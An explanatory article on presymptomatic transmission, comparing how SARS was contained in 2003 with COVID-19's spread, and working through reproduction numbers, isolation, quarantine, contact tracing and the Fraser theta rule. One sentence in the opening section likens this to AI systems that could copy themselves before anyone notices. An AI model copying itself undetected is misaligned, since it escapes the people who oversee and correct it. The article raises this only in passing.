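# Presymptomatic spread and why SARS was contained but COVID-19 was not

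## What decides whether an outbreak dies out

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and COVID-19 are respiratory diseases caused by closely related viruses. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, spread along air routes to 29 countries and territories, and had stopped spreading by July 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final count of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. COVID-19 began spreading in the Chinese city of Wuhan around the end of 2019, and its virus still circulates worldwide. WHO's *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2026) reports over 779 million confirmed cases and over seven million confirmed deaths by late June 2026. These totals are undercounts. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died in 2020 to 2023 than past trends would predict, including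 indirect deaths, such as those from disrupted health care.

Health authorities responded to both SARS and COVID-19 by isolating sick people and by tracing and quarantining the people they might have infected. Against COVID-19 they added mass testing, lockdowns and eventually vaccines. Why did isolation, tracing and quarantine end the SARS epidemic when a far larger effort failed to end COVID-19? Researchers now ask a similar question about AI systems that could copy themselves before anyone notices.

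### Reproduction numbers and the speed of growth

The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one case infects in a given population when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. The effective reproduction number (R) is the same average given current immunity and control measures, so it changes from week to week as people react. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

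The time scale comes from the generation time, which is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Suppose 100 people catch a disease on the same day, and every infected person infects others exactly five days after catching it.

| Generation | Day | New cases if R = 2 | New cases if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 80 |
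| 2 | 10 | 400 | 64 |
| 3 | 15 | 800 | 51 |
| 4 | 20 | 1,600 | 41 |

After four generations the total is 3,100 cases with R at 2 and about 336 with R at 0.8. If nothing changed, the outbreak with R at 0.8 would stop at roughly 500 cases, but it would take more than three months for new cases to fall below one per generation. With R at 0.5 the same decline would take about five weeks. Any R below 1 is enough in principle to end an outbreak, but people have to keep the measures going for much less time if R is well below 1.

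In a real outbreak, R can fall below 1 quickly. In *Transmission dynamics and epidemiological characteristics of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant infections in Guangdong* (2022), Kang, Xin and colleagues reconstructed a COVID-19 outbreak of 167 known infections in southern China in May and June 2021. They estimated that R peaked at 9.7 on 25 May, fell below 1 by 6 June and was 0.49 on 18 June. The local government had used nearly every measure available to it, including repeated mass testing and lockdowns.

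How fast an unchecked outbreak grows follows from R0 and the generation time together:

doubling time ≈ ln(2) × generation time / (R0 − 1)

The formula comes from the simplest epidemic model, in which infectious people infect others at one constant rate and recover at another, γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infectious people at time t is I₀ × e^(γ(R0 − 1)t), where I₀ is the initial number. This number has doubled when the exponent reaches ln(2), or about 0.69. Solving for t and replacing 1/γ with the generation time, which equals it in this model, gives the formula. *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* (Milwid, Steriu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the steps.

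For early COVID-19, *Epidemiological parameters of COVID-19 and its implication for infectivity among patients* reports a median generation time of 4.6 days in China, and Kang and colleagues cite an R0 of 2.2 for the original virus. The doubling time is then 0.69 × 4.6 / (2.2 − 1), or about 2.7 days. At that pace, a one-week delay in responding leads to roughly six times as many cases.

The formula gives only an approximate doubling time. For the outbreak in the table, with R at 2 and a generation time of five days, it gives 3.5 days, yet new cases in the table double every five. They differ because the table has each person infect others exactly five days after being infected, while the simple model behind the formula spreads infections out, so that some happen early and start new chains sooner, which speeds up growth. Real diseases mostly fall between these extremes. In Guangdong, cases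 grew by about 0.33 a day before controls took hold, doubling every 2.1 days. With Kang and colleagues' R0 of 4.9 and an interval of 6.3 days between successive cases, the formula gives a doubling time of 1.1 days, and the method of the table gives about 2.7. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, therefore offer the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It works best when R0 is close to 1.

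### Infectious before ill

The latent period is the time from catching an infection to becoming able to infect others, while the incubation period lasts until the first symptoms. People often use the terms interchangeably, and the two periods are the same length for a disease in which infectiousness and symptoms begin together. When the latent period is shorter, people can spread the infection before they feel ill.

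Kang and colleagues' averages for the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus show what this looks like in a single case.

| Days since infection | What happens | Infectious? | Symptoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person catches the virus | No | No |
| 1 to 3 | The virus multiplies; tests are still negative | No | No |
| 3.9 | Latent period ends; tests turn positive | Yes | No |
| 4.5 | Infectiousness peaks | Yes | No |
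| 5.8 | Incubation period ends; the person feels ill | Yes, but falling | Yes |
| 9.8 | Nearly all onward infections have already happened | Hardly | Possibly |

In this average case, the person is infectious for almost two days before symptoms give them a reason to stay at home, and their infectiousness peaks during that time. SARS followed the opposite pattern. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* (Demers, Fagan and colleagues, 2023) classes it among the diseases whose symptoms typically begin well before infectiousness starts or peaks.

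Individuals vary widely around these averages. In *The latency time of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant in infection- and vaccine-naive individuals*, Arntzen, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2025) found a median latent period of only 1.8 days in Ho Chi Minh City, but one person in twenty had a latent period of about 11 days or more. The gap between the latent and incubation periods is also smaller in some data. In *Latent and incubation periods of Delta, BA.1, and BA.2 variant cases*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analysed ten Chinese outbreaks and found a gap of 0.76 days for Delta and around a day for two early forms of the Omicron variant.

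A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes the start of infectiousness directly. All three teams used the first positive test as a stand-in, but a test can detect viral genetic material before there is enough live virus to infect anyone. In *Onset and window of SARS-CoV-2 infectiousness and temporal correlation with symptom onset*, Hakki, Zhou and colleagues (2022) checked this by taking daily swabs from recently exposed people in Britain and trying to grow virus from them. Before symptoms began, 24 of 38 cases had detectable genetic material, but only 7 of 35 had live virus. Live virus peaked a median of three days after symptoms started, whereas Kang and colleagues place the peak of infectiousness 1.3 days before symptoms.

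Part of that disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. Hakki and colleagues measured virus in the nose and throat. Kang and colleagues worked out who had infected whom in an outbreak where the authorities were quickly isolating sick people. Isolated people infect few others, however much virus they carry, so fewer transmissions happen late in the illness and the recorded ones skew early. Kang and colleagues' estimates fit this reading, since their peak moved from about the day of first symptoms to more than a day earlier as the outbreak came under control. Their timeline is therefore more reliable as a record of when transmission happened under heavy control than as a guide to the biology of the virus.

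Presymptomatic transmission is spread by someone who has no symptoms yet but later develops them, while asymptomatic transmission is spread by someone who never does. Telling them apart requires following the person for a week or two. The distinction matters for control because a presymptomatic case eventually falls ill, and health workers can then look for the people infected in the meantime, even if they start late. An asymptomatic case never develops symptoms that would prompt this search.

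The proportion of cases that are asymptomatic depends partly on the definition used. In the outbreaks that Li and colleagues studied, 12 of 672 people with Delta had no symptoms, compared with 154 of 885 with Omicron. Demers and colleagues cite estimates for COVID-19 that range from under 1% to 90%. In their own model, they count people as asymptomatic if their symptoms are too mild for them to consider themselves ill, and they assume that 75% of cases meet this definition. This broad definition is arguably the useful one for outbreak response, because people who mistake an infection for tiredness do not call a doctor.

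### What sets the basic measures in motion

Isolation means separating people known to be ill from others. Quarantine means separating people who were exposed but are not known to be infected. In contact tracing, health workers interview a known case and then find the people that case may have infected, so that they can be quarantined. Health workers can also trace backwards to find the person who infected the case. The review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) recommends backward tracing for diseases with superspreading, in which a few cases cause most of the infections. Finding the source can lead to a cluster of other people infected at the same event.

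Isolation, contact tracing and quarantine all depend on a recognisable sign of infection. Isolation and tracing cannot begin until someone recognises a case, and quarantine must then wait for tracing to identify that person's contacts. A delay in recognising the case therefore delays all three measures.

The Delta timeline shows how little time this leaves. Suppose Anna infects Ben when she is most infectious, 4.5 days after her own infection. She feels ill on day 5.8. Ben, an average case, becomes infectious 3.9 days after catching the virus, on Anna's day 8.4. Health workers therefore have about two and a half days to test Anna, get the result, interview her and reach Ben. If they reach him in time, he infects nobody outside quarantine. If the test alone takes three days, Ben is already infecting others when they call, and they have to trace those people too. With a disease that people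 can pass on only some days after their symptoms begin, prompt isolation would have stopped Anna from infecting Ben.

Testing can find infections in people who feel well, and Thompson and colleagues point to the mass testing of the COVID-19 years as a way to make an outbreak with much silent transmission more controllable. But mass testing requires an accurate test in large quantities, which isn't available when a new disease first appears. Until then, cases have to be recognised by their symptoms, which is easy if the illness is distinctive but harder if it causes only a cough in winter, which could be any of several infections. Control in the first weeks of an outbreak therefore depends heavily on how much transmission occurs before a case becomes recognisable, and Fraser and colleagues expressed this as a numerical rule in 2004.

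### What "contained" means

Here an outbreak counts as contained when ongoing transmission has ended, in a stated place or worldwide. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) for 2 July, on Toronto, explains that in practice WHO considered a chain of SARS transmission broken once 20 days, twice the ten-day incubation period, had passed without a new case. Anyone infected by the last known patient should have fallen ill within the first ten days, and the second ten allow for a missed link. Three days later, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported that Taiwan had met the same test and that all known chains worldwide were broken. UN News' *SARS outbreaks contained worldwide but threat remains, UN health agency reports* (2003) covered the announcement and WHO's warning that the disease could return. Because the 20-day rule relies on detecting cases by their symptoms, it gives much weaker evidence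 that transmission has stopped if many infected people never look ill.

Thompson and colleagues list two definitions besides local elimination: holding R below 1, and keeping the number of severe cases manageable. Whether COVID-19 counts as controlled depends on the definition. Vaccination has arguably kept severe cases manageable, and New Zealand and several other countries pursued local elimination for a time, but nobody has contained the disease worldwide.

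Small outbreaks can also end by chance, because R is an average and any one case may infect nobody. If R is 2, all cases are equally likely to spread the disease, and infections happen at random, a single case infects nobody about 14% of the time, and the whole chain it starts dies out about 20% of the time. If R is still 2 but cases differ more, so that many infect nobody and a few infect several, the chain is more likely to die out. Under one standard assumption (a geometric distribution), the chance is 50%. With ten separate cases instead of one, the chance that all their chains die out falls from 50% to about one in a thousand.

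A country may avoid an outbreak by chance rather than through control measures. WHO's final SARS figures list 27 cases in the United States, all in people infected abroad, and 63 in Viet Nam, only one of them imported. Chance and differences in how quickly hospitals isolated patients may each explain part of that gap, but the case counts alone cannot show how much.

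## 2002 to 2004: How SARS was contained

### From Guangdong to Beijing and Toronto

The first known SARS patients fell ill in Guangdong, a province in southern China, in mid-November 2002. By January, first cases had appeared in seven cities there, and investigators found no link between these cases. WHO's *Consensus document on the epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) reports that more than a third of the people who fell ill before February had jobs handling food, such as slaughtering animals or cooking. The virus had therefore probably passed from animals to people more than once.

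From mid-January most new cases arose in hospitals and in patients' households. One patient in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, started a chain of 82 cases in two hospitals. A third hospital, with effective infection control, then treated the same patient without transmission. On 11 February WHO received its first official report of the outbreak, which listed 305 people ill and five dead. Its investigators did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April.

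By then the disease had reached four continents. On 21 February a professor of medicine from Guangzhou had checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. According to *The role of the hotel industry in the response to emerging epidemics*, he infected at least seven other guests and visitors on his floor: three from Singapore, two from Canada, one from Vietnam and one local man. Outbreaks followed in Singapore, Toronto and Hanoi. The local man entered Hong Kong's Prince of Wales Hospital on 3 March and infected at least 125 people there, according to *Transmission dynamics of the etiological agent of SARS in Hong Kong* (Riley, Fraser and colleagues, 2003). WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, but the man did not mention his hotel visit until a week later, after repeated questioning.

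Several travellers brought the virus to Beijing, where the largest outbreak began on 5 March. At its peak in late April, hospitals admitted more than 100 SARS patients a day. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) reports a total of 2,521 probable cases.

Six places had all but 116 of the world's 8,096 cases, according to WHO's final figures.

| Place | Cases | Deaths | Health workers' share of cases | First patient fell ill | Last patient fell ill |
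|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | 19% | 16 Nov 2002 | 3 June 2003 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 22% | 15 Feb 2003 | 31 May 2003 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 20% | 25 Feb 2003 | 15 June 2003 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 43% | 23 Feb 2003 | 12 June 2003 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 41% | 25 Feb 2003 | 5 May 2003 |
| Viet Nam | 63 | 5 | 57% | 23 Feb 2003 | 14 April 2003 |

Doctors diagnosed most of these cases from symptoms and exposure, so the counts are approximate. Taiwan later discarded 325 of the 674 cases it had reported by 5 July 2003, when WHO announced the end of transmission.

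### Most infectious in the second week of illness

The timing of infectiousness gave health workers a large advantage. *Clinical progression and viral load in a community outbreak of coronavirus-associated SARS* (Peiris, Chu and colleagues, 2003) followed 75 patients from Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing estate, for three weeks, and measured the amount of viral genetic material in nose and throat fluid from 14 of them. Shedding Hub, a public database of such measurements, lists the sampling days as 5, 10 and 15 after symptoms began. The amount was highest on day 10, and by day 15 it had fallen below its level at admission.

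The group was small, at 14 patients, and with only three sampling days the true peak could lie anywhere between days 5 and 15. A larger set of Hong Kong samples, summarised by WHO, shows the same rise and fall. Among 392 patients, nose and throat samples tested positive in 31% of cases in the first two days of illness, nearly 60% between days 6 and 14, and 13% after three weeks.

Viral genetic material is only an indirect measure of infectiousness, but records of who infected whom support the same conclusion. In Singapore, patients infected few others if hospitals isolated them within five days of their first symptoms. On 15 March a 72-year-old man with SARS boarded a flight out of Hong Kong, and WHO linked 24 further cases to that flight. Fourteen of the infected passengers later flew while ill themselves, on five flights in all, and only one of those flights led to a possible new infection.

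WHO mentions anecdotal reports from Canada of SARS spreading early in the illness, and one patient in Europe infected someone within two days of falling ill. But when Lipsitch, Cohen and colleagues (2003) reviewed the evidence in May 2003, in *Transmission Dynamics and Control of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, nobody had reported transmission before symptoms. Fraser and colleagues later estimated that less than 11% of SARS transmission happened before symptoms.

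Doctors could still mistake a temporary improvement for recovery just as the amount of virus approached its peak. Fever and pneumonia often improved in the first week, but 85% of Peiris and colleagues' patients developed a new fever after about nine days on average. In May, WHO warned hospitals against relaxing isolation after such an improvement (CIDRAP, *Overblown immune response may aggravate SARS symptoms*).

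SARS also made most known patients ill enough to need hospital care. Tsui, Kwok and colleagues (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, described 323 patients at one Hong Kong hospital. Pneumonia progressed rapidly in 64% of them, 21% needed intensive care and 13% needed a ventilator. A study of hospital patients excludes people whose infections were too mild to bring them in. To look for such people, researchers tested 450 samples from Hong Kong blood donors for antibodies to the virus and found none. That result rules out a very large hidden epidemic, but it is compatible with an infection rate of up to about 0.7%, which in Hong Kong would be more than 40,000 people.

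The tracing records are stronger evidence that few infections went unseen. WHO reports that over 90% of Hong Kong's cases were linked to a known case or cluster. But *SARS Transmission, Risk Factors, and Prevention in Hong Kong* (Lau, Tsui and colleagues, 2004) found no known source for 29% of 1,192 patients. Those patients were more likely than comparable uninfected people to have visited a hospital, Amoy Gardens or mainland China, so many of them probably caught the virus in outbreaks the authorities already knew about.

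Hospitals became the main sites of spread because SARS patients were severely ill and were most infectious late in their illness, after they had been admitted. They were often in crowded wards, and staff sometimes had to insert a breathing tube, a procedure that can spray virus into the air. At the Prince of Wales Hospital, SARS infected every medical student who visited a patient in a bed next to the first case, half of those who only entered the same cubicle, and none of those who only entered the ward. Health workers made up 21% of cases worldwide. In Singapore, *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* traces 188 cases to one outbreak that ran through three hospitals. Although hospital spread made many nurses and doctors ill, it also meant that much of the transmission took place where managers could change the rules within days.

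### How far R fell, and what lowered it

In June 2003 *Science* published two analyses of SARS that both estimated R0 at about 3. Lipsitch and colleagues based their estimate on how fast cases grew in Hong Kong, which had reported 425 cases by 28 March, 41 days after its first case and just before the city introduced specific control measures. If cases grew exponentially from one to 425 in those 41 days, the growth rate λ was ln(425)/41, or 0.148 a day, and cases doubled every 4.7 days.

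To get from growth to R0, they needed the serial interval (V), which is the time from a patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone that patient infected. It averaged 8.4 days in Singapore. Their formula is:

R0 ≈ 1 + λV + f(1 − f)(λV)²

Here f is the latent period as a fraction of the serial interval. The first two terms come from rearranging the doubling-time formula in the previous section, with the serial interval in place of the generation time, and the third corrects for the latent period. With λV at 1.24 and f at 0.7, R0 is 1 + 1.24 + 0.32, or about 2.6. Serial intervals of 8 to 12 days give values from 2.2 to 3.6. When Lipsitch and colleagues also allowed for variation in how many people each patient infected, the plausible range widened to between 1.5 and 7.7. One or two superspreading events early in an outbreak can make a disease look far more transmissible than it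 usually is.

Riley and colleagues used detailed records of 1,512 Hong Kong cases to build a model of the city's districts. In the model, people catch the virus, become infectious, fall ill, enter hospital and then recover or die. The team ran it many times with random variation to find the values that best matched the weekly case numbers. They handled two large clusters separately, one at the Prince of Wales Hospital and one at Amoy Gardens that infected more than 300 people, probably through the sewage system. Apart from those clusters, they estimated that each early case infected 2.7 others (range 2.2 to 3.7). About half of that transmission occurred in hospitals.

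By the same measure, R in Hong Kong was down to 1.0 by 21 March, and by 10 April it was 0.14.

Faster admission to hospital explains part of the fall in transmission. *Epidemiological determinants of spread of causal agent of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) found that Hong Kong patients reached hospital three to five days after their first symptoms on average, and that delays were longer early in the epidemic. Riley and colleagues estimated that the delay had shortened by about a day by 26 March, and that this reduced transmission by only 9%. They attributed most of the fall to fewer contacts between people and better infection control in hospitals.

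The analysis is good evidence that R fell steeply, but much poorer evidence of how much each measure contributed. The model assumes that patients are equally infectious from their first symptoms until they enter hospital, whereas the viral-load data suggest that infectiousness was still rising. Riley and colleagues calculated that if it does rise, the day saved by faster admission could have reduced transmission by as much as 34%. Their estimate for contacts and infection control is whatever reduction faster admission does not account for. It therefore includes any infections that contact tracing and quarantine prevented, because the model has no separate term for those measures.

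Lipsitch and colleagues took a simpler approach to control measures:

R with measures = R × (1 − q) × (D₂ / D₁)

In this formula, q is the fraction of infected contacts whom health workers quarantine before they become infectious, D₁ is how long a patient normally infects others, and D₂ is how long a patient does so when hospitals isolate patients faster. If R starts at 3, quarantining a third of infected contacts and halving the time patients spend infecting others reduces it to 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. Doing slightly better on either measure would end the outbreak, so when R0 is moderate, neither measure has to be close to perfect.

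In Singapore, patients who fell ill in the first week of the outbreak infected an average of seven people each. That average dropped to 1.6 in the second week and was below 1 in most later weeks.

### Quarantine and the cases it missed

The affected cities used much the same measures. Singapore and Beijing isolated patients, quarantined their contacts and watched those contacts for symptoms, so that anyone who fell ill was isolated sooner. Beijing, Singapore and Hong Kong sent patients to designated SARS hospitals, while Toronto relied on separate wards. Taiwan's government persuaded people to check often for fever and to report quickly to special clinics.

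Quarantine usually meant staying at home. According to *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada*, Toronto's health department told people in quarantine not to go out or have visitors, to wear a mask in any room they shared and to take their temperature twice a day. The study reports that more than 15,000 people were quarantined. Cetron and Simone (2004) say in *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox* that the city recommended quarantine for 30,000 people and had to issue enforcement orders in only 27 instances.

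Very few of the people under quarantine or observation developed SARS. Hong Kong monitored 19,386 family and social contacts of patients, of whom 223 (1.2%) developed the disease. Among the 1,158 confined to their homes, 28 (2.4%) did. Taiwan's government tried to quarantine more than 150,000 people, many of them travellers from affected areas, and *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* reports only 24 confirmed cases among them.

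Quarantine may have been useful despite its low yield, because most contacts of any patient escape infection and nobody can tell in advance which ones will fall ill. A more revealing measure is the share of all patients who were already under observation when their symptoms began. In Taiwan it was 24 of 480 confirmed cases, or 5%. In Hong Kong it was 223, about an eighth of the final total, although that figure leaves out exposed hospital staff. Most patients in both places were not under observation when they fell ill, yet the epidemic ended. Tracing and quarantine helped, but SARS control did not depend on finding people before they felt ill, because patients the tracers had missed could still go to hospital after three to five days of symptoms, before the most infectious part of the illness.

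It is hard to say how much quarantine helped. In *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario*, Bondy, Russell and colleagues (2009) pointed out that six years of published accounts included no estimate of how many infections quarantine prevented. They proposed comparing the number of people infected by patients who were in quarantine when their symptoms began with the number infected by patients who were not.

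### A few patients caused most of the spread

SARS spread unevenly, which averages don't show. Five patients directly infected 103 of Singapore's first 201 cases. *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Chen, Chow and colleagues, 2006) found that only 22 of 98 patients at Singapore's Tan Tock Seng Hospital had infected anyone.

Because most SARS patients infected nobody, most imported cases would have caused no outbreak even in a country that responded slowly. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* argues that the absence of a superspreading event was probably the main reason many countries had imported cases but no epidemic, more important than preparedness or prompt isolation. If so, the lack of an outbreak in the United States is weaker evidence of good control than it seems, and Hanoi's outbreak was partly bad luck. The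 places that ended large outbreaks are a better test of control measures, because hundreds of simultaneous chains of transmission rarely die out by luck alone.

Superspreading also meant that a single event could restart the epidemic even when R looked safely low. Riley and colleagues calculated that, with ordinary transmission down to 0.14 new infections per case and a typical cluster of 250 people, cases would grow again only if more than one infection in 300 set off a cluster. Hong Kong had seen two such clusters in over 1,500 infections. That rate was comfortably below the threshold, but keeping it there depended on hospitals recognising SARS patients, since many of the large clusters began around a severely ill person whom staff had not yet identified or isolated.

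### Toronto's second wave

Toronto's first wave began with a guest from the Metropole Hotel, whose relative then went to a local hospital. Almost 100 workers at three hospitals fell ill before strict precautions curbed the outbreak. In the spring it seemed to be over, and hospitals relaxed the precautions.

At least one SARS patient had escaped notice. A 96-year-old man had entered an orthopaedic ward on 22 March with a fractured pelvis. He became ill on 2 April and developed fever, diarrhoea and pneumonia. His doctors had other plausible explanations, since he might have inhaled food or fluid into his lungs and he had a bowel infection common in hospitals. Nobody recognised SARS, and the virus kept spreading among patients, staff and visitors.

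On 20 May, a rehabilitation hospital reported five patients with fever, one of whom had come from the same orthopaedic ward. Investigators reviewed the pneumonia cases at the first hospital and found eight missed cases of SARS. Of the 74 people whose cases Ontario recorded between 15 April and 9 June, 67 had caught the virus in that hospital. *Hospital Preparedness and SARS* (Loutfy, Wallington and colleagues, 2004) reports 90 confirmed cases in the second phase and more than 9,000 people who had contact with a confirmed or possible case.

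The virus had not changed between the two waves. Most transmission still occurred after symptoms began, but in elderly patients with other illnesses the symptoms were not distinctive, and for seven weeks they did not lead to isolation. For control purposes, a patient whose SARS goes unrecognised is much like an infectious person without symptoms. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004) identified unrecognised patients as a primary source of spread in both places. Taiwan detected only 23 probable cases in its first month, but then a lapse in infection control at one hospital let the outbreak spread into the community.

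Once Toronto's doctors knew what to look for, the same measures worked again. The city detected its last case on 12 June, about three weeks after the alarm, and isolated the patient at once. Canadian health officials concluded that they might have caught the second wave earlier if every hospital in the area had kept checking staff and patients for fever.

### Escapes from laboratories

After July 2003, the SARS virus infected people again several times, in some cases in laboratories that were studying it. One worker in Singapore and one in Taiwan caught it in 2003, but neither infection started an outbreak. A more serious escape occurred in Beijing, where two researchers at the National Institute of Virology developed SARS in late March and mid-April 2004. The authorities did not report the outbreak until 22 April, some weeks after the first researcher fell ill, and closed the institute the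 next day. By then the virus had already spread from person to person. ES Magazine's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Contained, But Biosafety Concerns Remain* reported that WHO declared the chain of transmission apparently broken more than a month after the last patient entered isolation. Investigators had still not established exactly how the researchers became infected.

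## 2004: The rule that links control to spread before symptoms

On 7 April 2004, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper by Fraser and colleagues explaining why isolation and contact tracing had been enough to stop SARS. The team, which included the researchers who led the Hong Kong analysis, also wanted to know whether the same measures would work against the next new disease before there was a vaccine or treatment for it.

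R0 alone was not enough, because it combines infections passed on before symptoms with those passed on after. Fraser and colleagues therefore looked for a second number that would separate the two and that health workers could estimate early in an outbreak.

### Infectiousness and symptoms as two curves

The model describes an infected person by two quantities that change with τ (tau), the time since infection. Infectiousness, β(τ), is the rate at which the person infects others. S(τ) is the probability that the person still has no symptoms. It starts at 1 and falls to zero if everybody eventually develops symptoms. If a tenth of infected people never do, it levels off at 0.1. S(τ) therefore lets the model account for both presymptomatic and asymptomatic transmission.

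Drawn on a graph, β(τ) typically rises to a peak and falls again. The area under the curve is the total number of people that one case infects, which is R0:

R0 = ∫ β(τ) dτ

The integral sign means adding up over all times from infection onwards. To find how much of the area comes from people without symptoms, one multiplies β by S at each moment and adds up again. Theta (θ) is that smaller area as a share of the whole:

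θ = ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ / ∫ β(τ) dτ

The sums are easier to follow with an invented disease and daily values in place of smooth curves.

| Day after infection | People infected that day | Share of cases still without symptoms | People infected by cases without symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
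| 6 | 0.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | | 1.20 |

This disease has an R0 of 3. An average case infects 1.2 people while free of symptoms, so θ is 1.2 / 3, or 0.40.

### How good isolation has to be

Isolation efficacy, εI, is the fraction of transmission occurring after symptoms appear that isolation prevents. It is 0.8 if hospitals isolate 80% of patients perfectly, or if they isolate every patient and prevent 80% of the infections each would have caused. In the main version of the model, isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear.

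An average case infects R0 × θ people before or without symptoms, and isolation has no effect on those infections. It would infect another R0 × (1 − θ) after falling ill, and isolation lets a fraction 1 − εI of these through. Adding the two parts gives the effective reproduction number:

R = R0θ + R0(1 − θ)(1 − εI) = R0(1 − εI + εIθ)

With perfect isolation, εI is 1 and the formula becomes R = R0θ. The outbreak declines only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other person before symptoms appear. Better hospitals or stricter orders cannot change this limit, because it depends on the course of the infection and on how people mix.

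Real isolation is imperfect, so it helps to know how much is enough. Setting R to 1 and solving for εI gives the minimum:

εI required = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − θ)

The top of the fraction is the share of all transmission that control measures must prevent to stop the outbreak growing. The bottom is the share that happens after symptoms start, which is the most that isolation can prevent. If the top is larger, the fraction is above 1, and isolation alone cannot end the outbreak, however well people carry it out.

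With R0 at 3, health workers have to prevent two-thirds of transmission to keep cases from rising. If θ is 0.10, isolation can prevent at most 90% of transmission, so the efficacy required is 0.667 / 0.90, or about 74%. Hospitals could miss a quarter of their patients and cases would still not rise. If θ is 0.40, as in the invented disease, isolation can prevent at most 60%, and the efficacy required is 0.667 / 0.60, or 111%, which is impossible. Even perfect isolation would leave R at 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. The outbreak would grow slowly, but after ten generations it would have about six times as many new cases per generation as at the start.

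A rise in θ can make an outbreak as hard to control as a rise in R0 can. In the easier example, where R0 is 3 and θ is 0.10, doubling R0 raises the required efficacy from 74% to 93%, while tripling θ instead raises it to 95%. This is why Fraser and colleagues concluded that control depends as much on θ as on R0. Parag (2024), in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, likewise criticises the habit of treating a larger reproduction number or faster growth as proof that an outbreak is harder to control.

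The threshold follows almost from arithmetic, since the infections that isolation fails to prevent must average fewer than one per case. Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing*, reached the same condition from different equations. They found that the share of transmission before isolation must be below 1/R0, whether health workers find the person through symptoms or through tracing. The value of θ for a particular disease is uncertain and depends on what prompts isolation. Fraser and colleagues note that θ for smallpox is higher if patients wait for the rash before isolating than if they isolate when their fever begins.

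### Delay has the same effect as a larger θ

People rarely isolate as soon as they feel ill. To account for this delay, Fraser and colleagues replaced S(τ) with the probability that a person has not yet been isolated by time τ, which depends on both the time from infection to symptoms and the time from symptoms to isolation. θ then becomes the share of transmission that occurs before isolation, and the rest of the rule stays the same. Any delay increases θ if patients are infectious during it.

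In the invented disease, a one-day delay in isolation moves each percentage in the table down a row. Half of all cases are not yet isolated on day 4, instead of a quarter, and 90% on day 3, instead of half. The number of people each case infects before isolation rises from 1.2 to about 1.9, and θ rises from 0.40 to 0.65. The delay allows more than a third of the infections that perfect isolation could have prevented.

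A delay in isolating people does less harm when the disease is slower. Fraser and colleagues give the example of an office worker who develops influenza symptoms but stays at work until the end of the day. That is a substantial delay for an infection that people pass on for only three or four days. People with smallpox have more warning, because fever comes before the main rash. Fraser and colleagues thought that in a known smallpox outbreak, most people would isolate themselves before they became infectious or very soon afterwards.

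### What contact tracing adds

If θ is above 1/R0, some other measure has to prevent people from infecting others before they have symptoms. Contact tracing can do this because it separates people from others when one of their contacts has symptoms, without waiting for them to develop their own.

How many infections contact tracing prevents depends on whether the infector or the contact falls ill first. The infector caught the infection earlier, but perhaps only slightly earlier, and incubation periods vary, so the contact may fall ill first. The extended model therefore tracks how long ago each person was infected and how long their infector had been infected at that point. A second efficacy, εT, is the proportion of a patient's infected contacts whom tracers quarantine.

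These equations generally need a computer, but one case can be solved by hand. It assumes that infectiousness is highest at the moment of infection and then fades at a constant rate, and that people develop symptoms at another constant rate, ν. Fraser and colleagues call the assumption about infectiousness unrealistic, but it makes the mechanism easier to see. If time is measured so that infectiousness fades at a rate of 1, θ is 1/(1 + ν). Under perfect isolation, a person stops infecting others on falling ill. If tracing is also perfect and immediate, the person stops as soon as either they or their infector falls ill. Each event happens at rate ν, so the combined rate is 2ν. The share of transmission that escapes therefore falls from 1/(1 + ν) to 1/(1 + 2ν), which equals θ/(2 − θ).

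For an R0 of 3, this gives:

| θ | R with perfect isolation | R with perfect isolation and tracing | Further reduction from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 0.25 |

When θ is 0.10, isolation alone ends the outbreak, so tracing adds little. At 0.40, tracing turns a growing outbreak into one that dies out. At 0.90 it barely helps, because by the time the infector falls ill, most contacts have already infected other people. With more realistic curves, tracing again helped most at intermediate values of θ. It could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation was more than 90% effective.

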